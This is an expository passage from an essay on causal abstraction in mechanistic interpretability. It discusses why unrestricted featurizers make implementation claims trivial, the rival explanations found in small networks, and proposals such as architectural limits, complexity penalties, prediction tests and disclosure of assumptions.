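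But meeting the counterfactual demand is not enough, because the earlier featurizer passed every swap with a variable, x1 AND x2, that the network never computed. That featurizer does not meet Chalmers's other requirement, that each part occupy a separate region. Each coordinate of φ(h) can depend on every neuron, and Chalmers warns that the extra structure is lost if an arbitrary global mapping may determine each part.

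Sutter and colleagues use this freedom to prove that unrestricted maps can align any network with any algorithm. In their general construction, every coordinate identifies the whole activation vector, much like Chalmers's parts that store full records. Unlike Chalmers's records, these don't grow, because a single exact real number can hold unlimited information. Running the network on a computer partly restores the limit on what a single coordinate can hold, since a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 values.

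Requiring each variable to occupy a separate region would exclude too much, because networks spread variables over many neurons and even a rotation mixes them. Chalmers leaves open whether a looser kind of independence would be enough, and mentions that ordinary computers also move a variable around in memory.

### Implementation relative to a set of translations

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard define a system as implementing an algorithm if we can first *translate* the system, re-describing its variables with an invertible map, and then group the new variables into a constructive abstraction. The definition is relative to a class C of permitted translations, which might contain only linear maps or every invertible map.

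They compare two circuits for hierarchical equality. The first computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then checks whether these two truth values are equal. The second has a variable D1 for whether the left pair matches and a variable D2 that computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. Its output copies D2, so D1 has no effect on the output.

Now translate the second circuit by keeping D1 and replacing D2 with "D1 equals D2".

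| Left pair matches | Right pair matches | D1 | D2 | "D1 equals D2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| True | False | True | False | False |
| False | True | False | False | True |
| False | False | False | True | False |

The last column always has the same value as "the right pair matches", so under this translation the second circuit implements the first. But to set "the left pair matches" to True, we fix only one variable in the first circuit, while in the second we have to fix D1 and also rewire D2 so that it compares only the right pair.

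If C contains every invertible map, the theorem makes implementation trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this, because such a map gives a person control over the system in the algorithm's terms. They add that not every implementation explains much, and that the right C may depend on the task and on whether the system is a brain or a network. This position is consistent, but it mostly moves the difficulty from deciding whether a network implements an algorithm to deciding whether the implementation explains anything.

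### Inputs that always agree

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a problem that arises even without a complicated map. In the example, a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, but its output depends only on x1. The two inputs are always equal, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

A simpler model with one input can then describe the original in two ways. The description is correct if that input corresponds to x1, but wrongly makes x2 the cause of the output if it corresponds to x2. The post shows that the second description also satisfies a standard definition of causal abstraction, including the interventions on intermediate variables that the definition requires. Changing x2 alone would expose the mistake, but that creates the input (0, 1), which the set-up excludes.

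Real data often has this problem in a milder form. In ordinary text, many properties almost always occur together, and a test that never separates them can't show which one the network uses.

### Counting the explanations that fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues tried to count how many rival explanations there are in practice. They trained a network to compute exclusive or, using two hidden layers of three units so that the network was small enough to search exhaustively.

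Researchers searched a tiny network for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations of the network in total.

Another search started from the algorithm and looked for neurons that matched it. There are 56 formulas for exclusive or with up to three levels of gates. The researchers tested only two and, without training a featurizer, found 159 ways to match them to groups of neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1. Each formula matched in several places.

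Increasing the size of each hidden layer from two to five units raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the search by circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search by algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Exclusive or has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so few swaps could tell algorithms apart. A richer task should rule out more algorithms, and the counts did fall when a network had to learn up to four logic gates at once. But a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

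There are four main proposals for choosing among maps that all fit.

### Maps the network could compute itself

The network's own architecture might limit which maps count. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe should have the same form as the component that reads the activations. At the last layer of a language model, that component is a linear map followed by a softmax, so the probe should be linear there. Elsewhere it can be more complex. The reason for this limit is that information can't affect the output if no later component can extract it.

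The researchers tested the idea on attention heads. A head scores each pair of words with the product (Kri) · (Qrj), where ri and rj are the words' activation vectors and K and Q are matrices. As a probe, they trained new matrices so that the scores would reproduce a sentence's grammatical tree. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT, 27.7 from ALBERT and 25.5 from RoBERTa, but much less from an untrained model. A version restricted to one matrix for both K and Q extracted only about 23 bits, so an overly simple probe would have underestimated the information the heads can extract.

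When Pimentel and colleagues used BERT's own heads instead of newly trained ones, however, none produced weights that looked much like the trees. They say explicitly that their method measures what a component could use, and that whether the component does use it is a separate question.

For featurizers, the principle would permit a variable only if later layers could compute it from h. It is unclear how many later layers should count. If all of them do, the principle permits the false variable in hierarchical equality, because the layers after the copying layer compare the objects. If only the next step counts, the principle excludes real variables, such as the second token in the onion code, which the recurrent network can't read until it has output the first token and subtracted it. The principle also covers only reading from the activations, but an interchange intervention also writes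 to them, through φ⁻¹.

### Charging for complexity

A waterfall has so many moving parts that someone could map its states to the moves of a chess program. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that the waterfall still isn't playing chess, because all the chess computation would happen in the mapping. Anyone able to compute the mapping could find the moves just as easily without the waterfall.

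It seems fairer to penalise a featurizer only for computation that the layer hasn't already done than to penalise every complicated map. As with probes, we can use the raw input as a baseline. For example, if a layer has compared two objects and stored the result on a curve, recovering the result from the curve may take far less computation than comparing the objects again from the raw input. We would then attribute the comparison to the layer.

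It is hard to measure how much work a map does. Complexity theory usually studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, but a particular network has a fixed size. The amount of work then depends on what we count, such as the map's layers, its parameters or the examples needed to train it. Researchers who study probes have proposed several such measures but have not settled on one.

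A simple map can also be wrong. Finding the false carry in Llama took only a rotation and a 2 × 2 matrix, whereas the onion code needs a nonlinear map. Simplicity doesn't settle the choice among circuits either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron, and report that sparsity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

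### Predicting new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard put more weight on prediction. They imagine a child who can solve hierarchical equality tasks with shapes and faces, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child solves the tasks by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, the original explanation was wrong or too broad.

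The same test can apply to a featurizer. A map fitted to one kind of input should help to predict what the network does with another kind, including where it will make mistakes. This is more demanding than repeating the swaps with new names, because the prediction concerns the network's ordinary behaviour. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how well models would do on variants of a task. For example, the answer to whether a price lies between two numbers shouldn't change when only the currency does.

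New kinds of intervention can also help. Suppose a fault in the second circuit above makes D1 wrong. The output is still right because it copies D2. In the translated description, "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches" are both wrong, and the errors cancel. If a single fault always appears as two cancelling faults in the translation, that is a good reason to reject the translation, even though every swap of the translated variables gives the predicted output.

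Good generalization still doesn't prove that the network performed the computation, because a featurizer that has learned a general rule generalizes too. We can also test only finitely many inputs. One reply to the forum post gives a way to construct, for any explanation that fits a finite set of inputs, another network that behaves identically on those inputs but differently on a new one.

A failed prediction isn't conclusive either, since the network may use a different method on new inputs. Another reply therefore proposes that explanations state when they hold. The false explanation in the puzzle would include the condition "x1 = x2". The post's author seems right to answer that this condition makes the predictions correct but doesn't make x2 the cause.

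### Choosing a map for a purpose

Perhaps there is no single right set of variables. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view of networks, that if an explanation lets people predict and control the behaviour they care about, it may not matter that other explanations would do as well. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a related proposal by Nanda and colleagues that researchers should judge their methods by success on practical tasks chosen to serve a larger goal.

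Joshi and colleagues make this view more precise by suggesting that different uses need different degrees of identifiability. Knowing the variables up to an invertible linear map and a shift is enough to classify inputs. Steering a model may require knowing only which block of coordinates holds the concept. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires knowing the individual coordinates.

They object to going further and dropping the question of what is inside the model. Success on a practical task is useful only if it carries over to the real goal. It may not carry over if a different internal mechanism could produce the same success but fail at the real goal. Their example is probes built on sparse autoencoders, which can work well on the data used to develop them and fail when the data changes.

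The false carry is another example. It works for someone who only wants to change Llama's sums by 10, but someone who monitors it to prevent carrying errors would be watching a direction that the model hardly needs. Both might describe their purpose as "controlling the carry", so the purpose has to be specific before we can use it to choose a map.

### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 propose that researchers state exactly what they claim and what the claim depends on. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state their *estimand*, the quantity that would answer their question, along with the interventions that define it and the set of explanations the evidence can't distinguish. For instance, changing some activations may make a model refuse the requests tested, but that doesn't show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism.

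In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. The wording of about half could suggest more than the method supports, though that figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a fixed procedure:

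1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
4. Test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

None of the ten papers in the first audit had such a section. Eight relied at least partly on a measure of success, such as IIA, when they needed to argue that the result singles out one explanation. The ten papers were hand-picked, so the numbers don't describe the field as a whole. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such sections, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details, so it can't show whether the full papers have them.

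Authors might paste the same paragraph into every paper, a risk Lin and Liu acknowledge. They want reviewers to distinguish real tests from empty formulas. Disclosure doesn't tell anyone which map to choose, but it can turn a vague doubt into something to test. For example, a paper reporting a carry variable in Llama would have to state the assumption that the direction separating sums with and without a carry is connected, in normal operation, to the direction that changes the answer. The intervention landscape gives evidence against that assumption.
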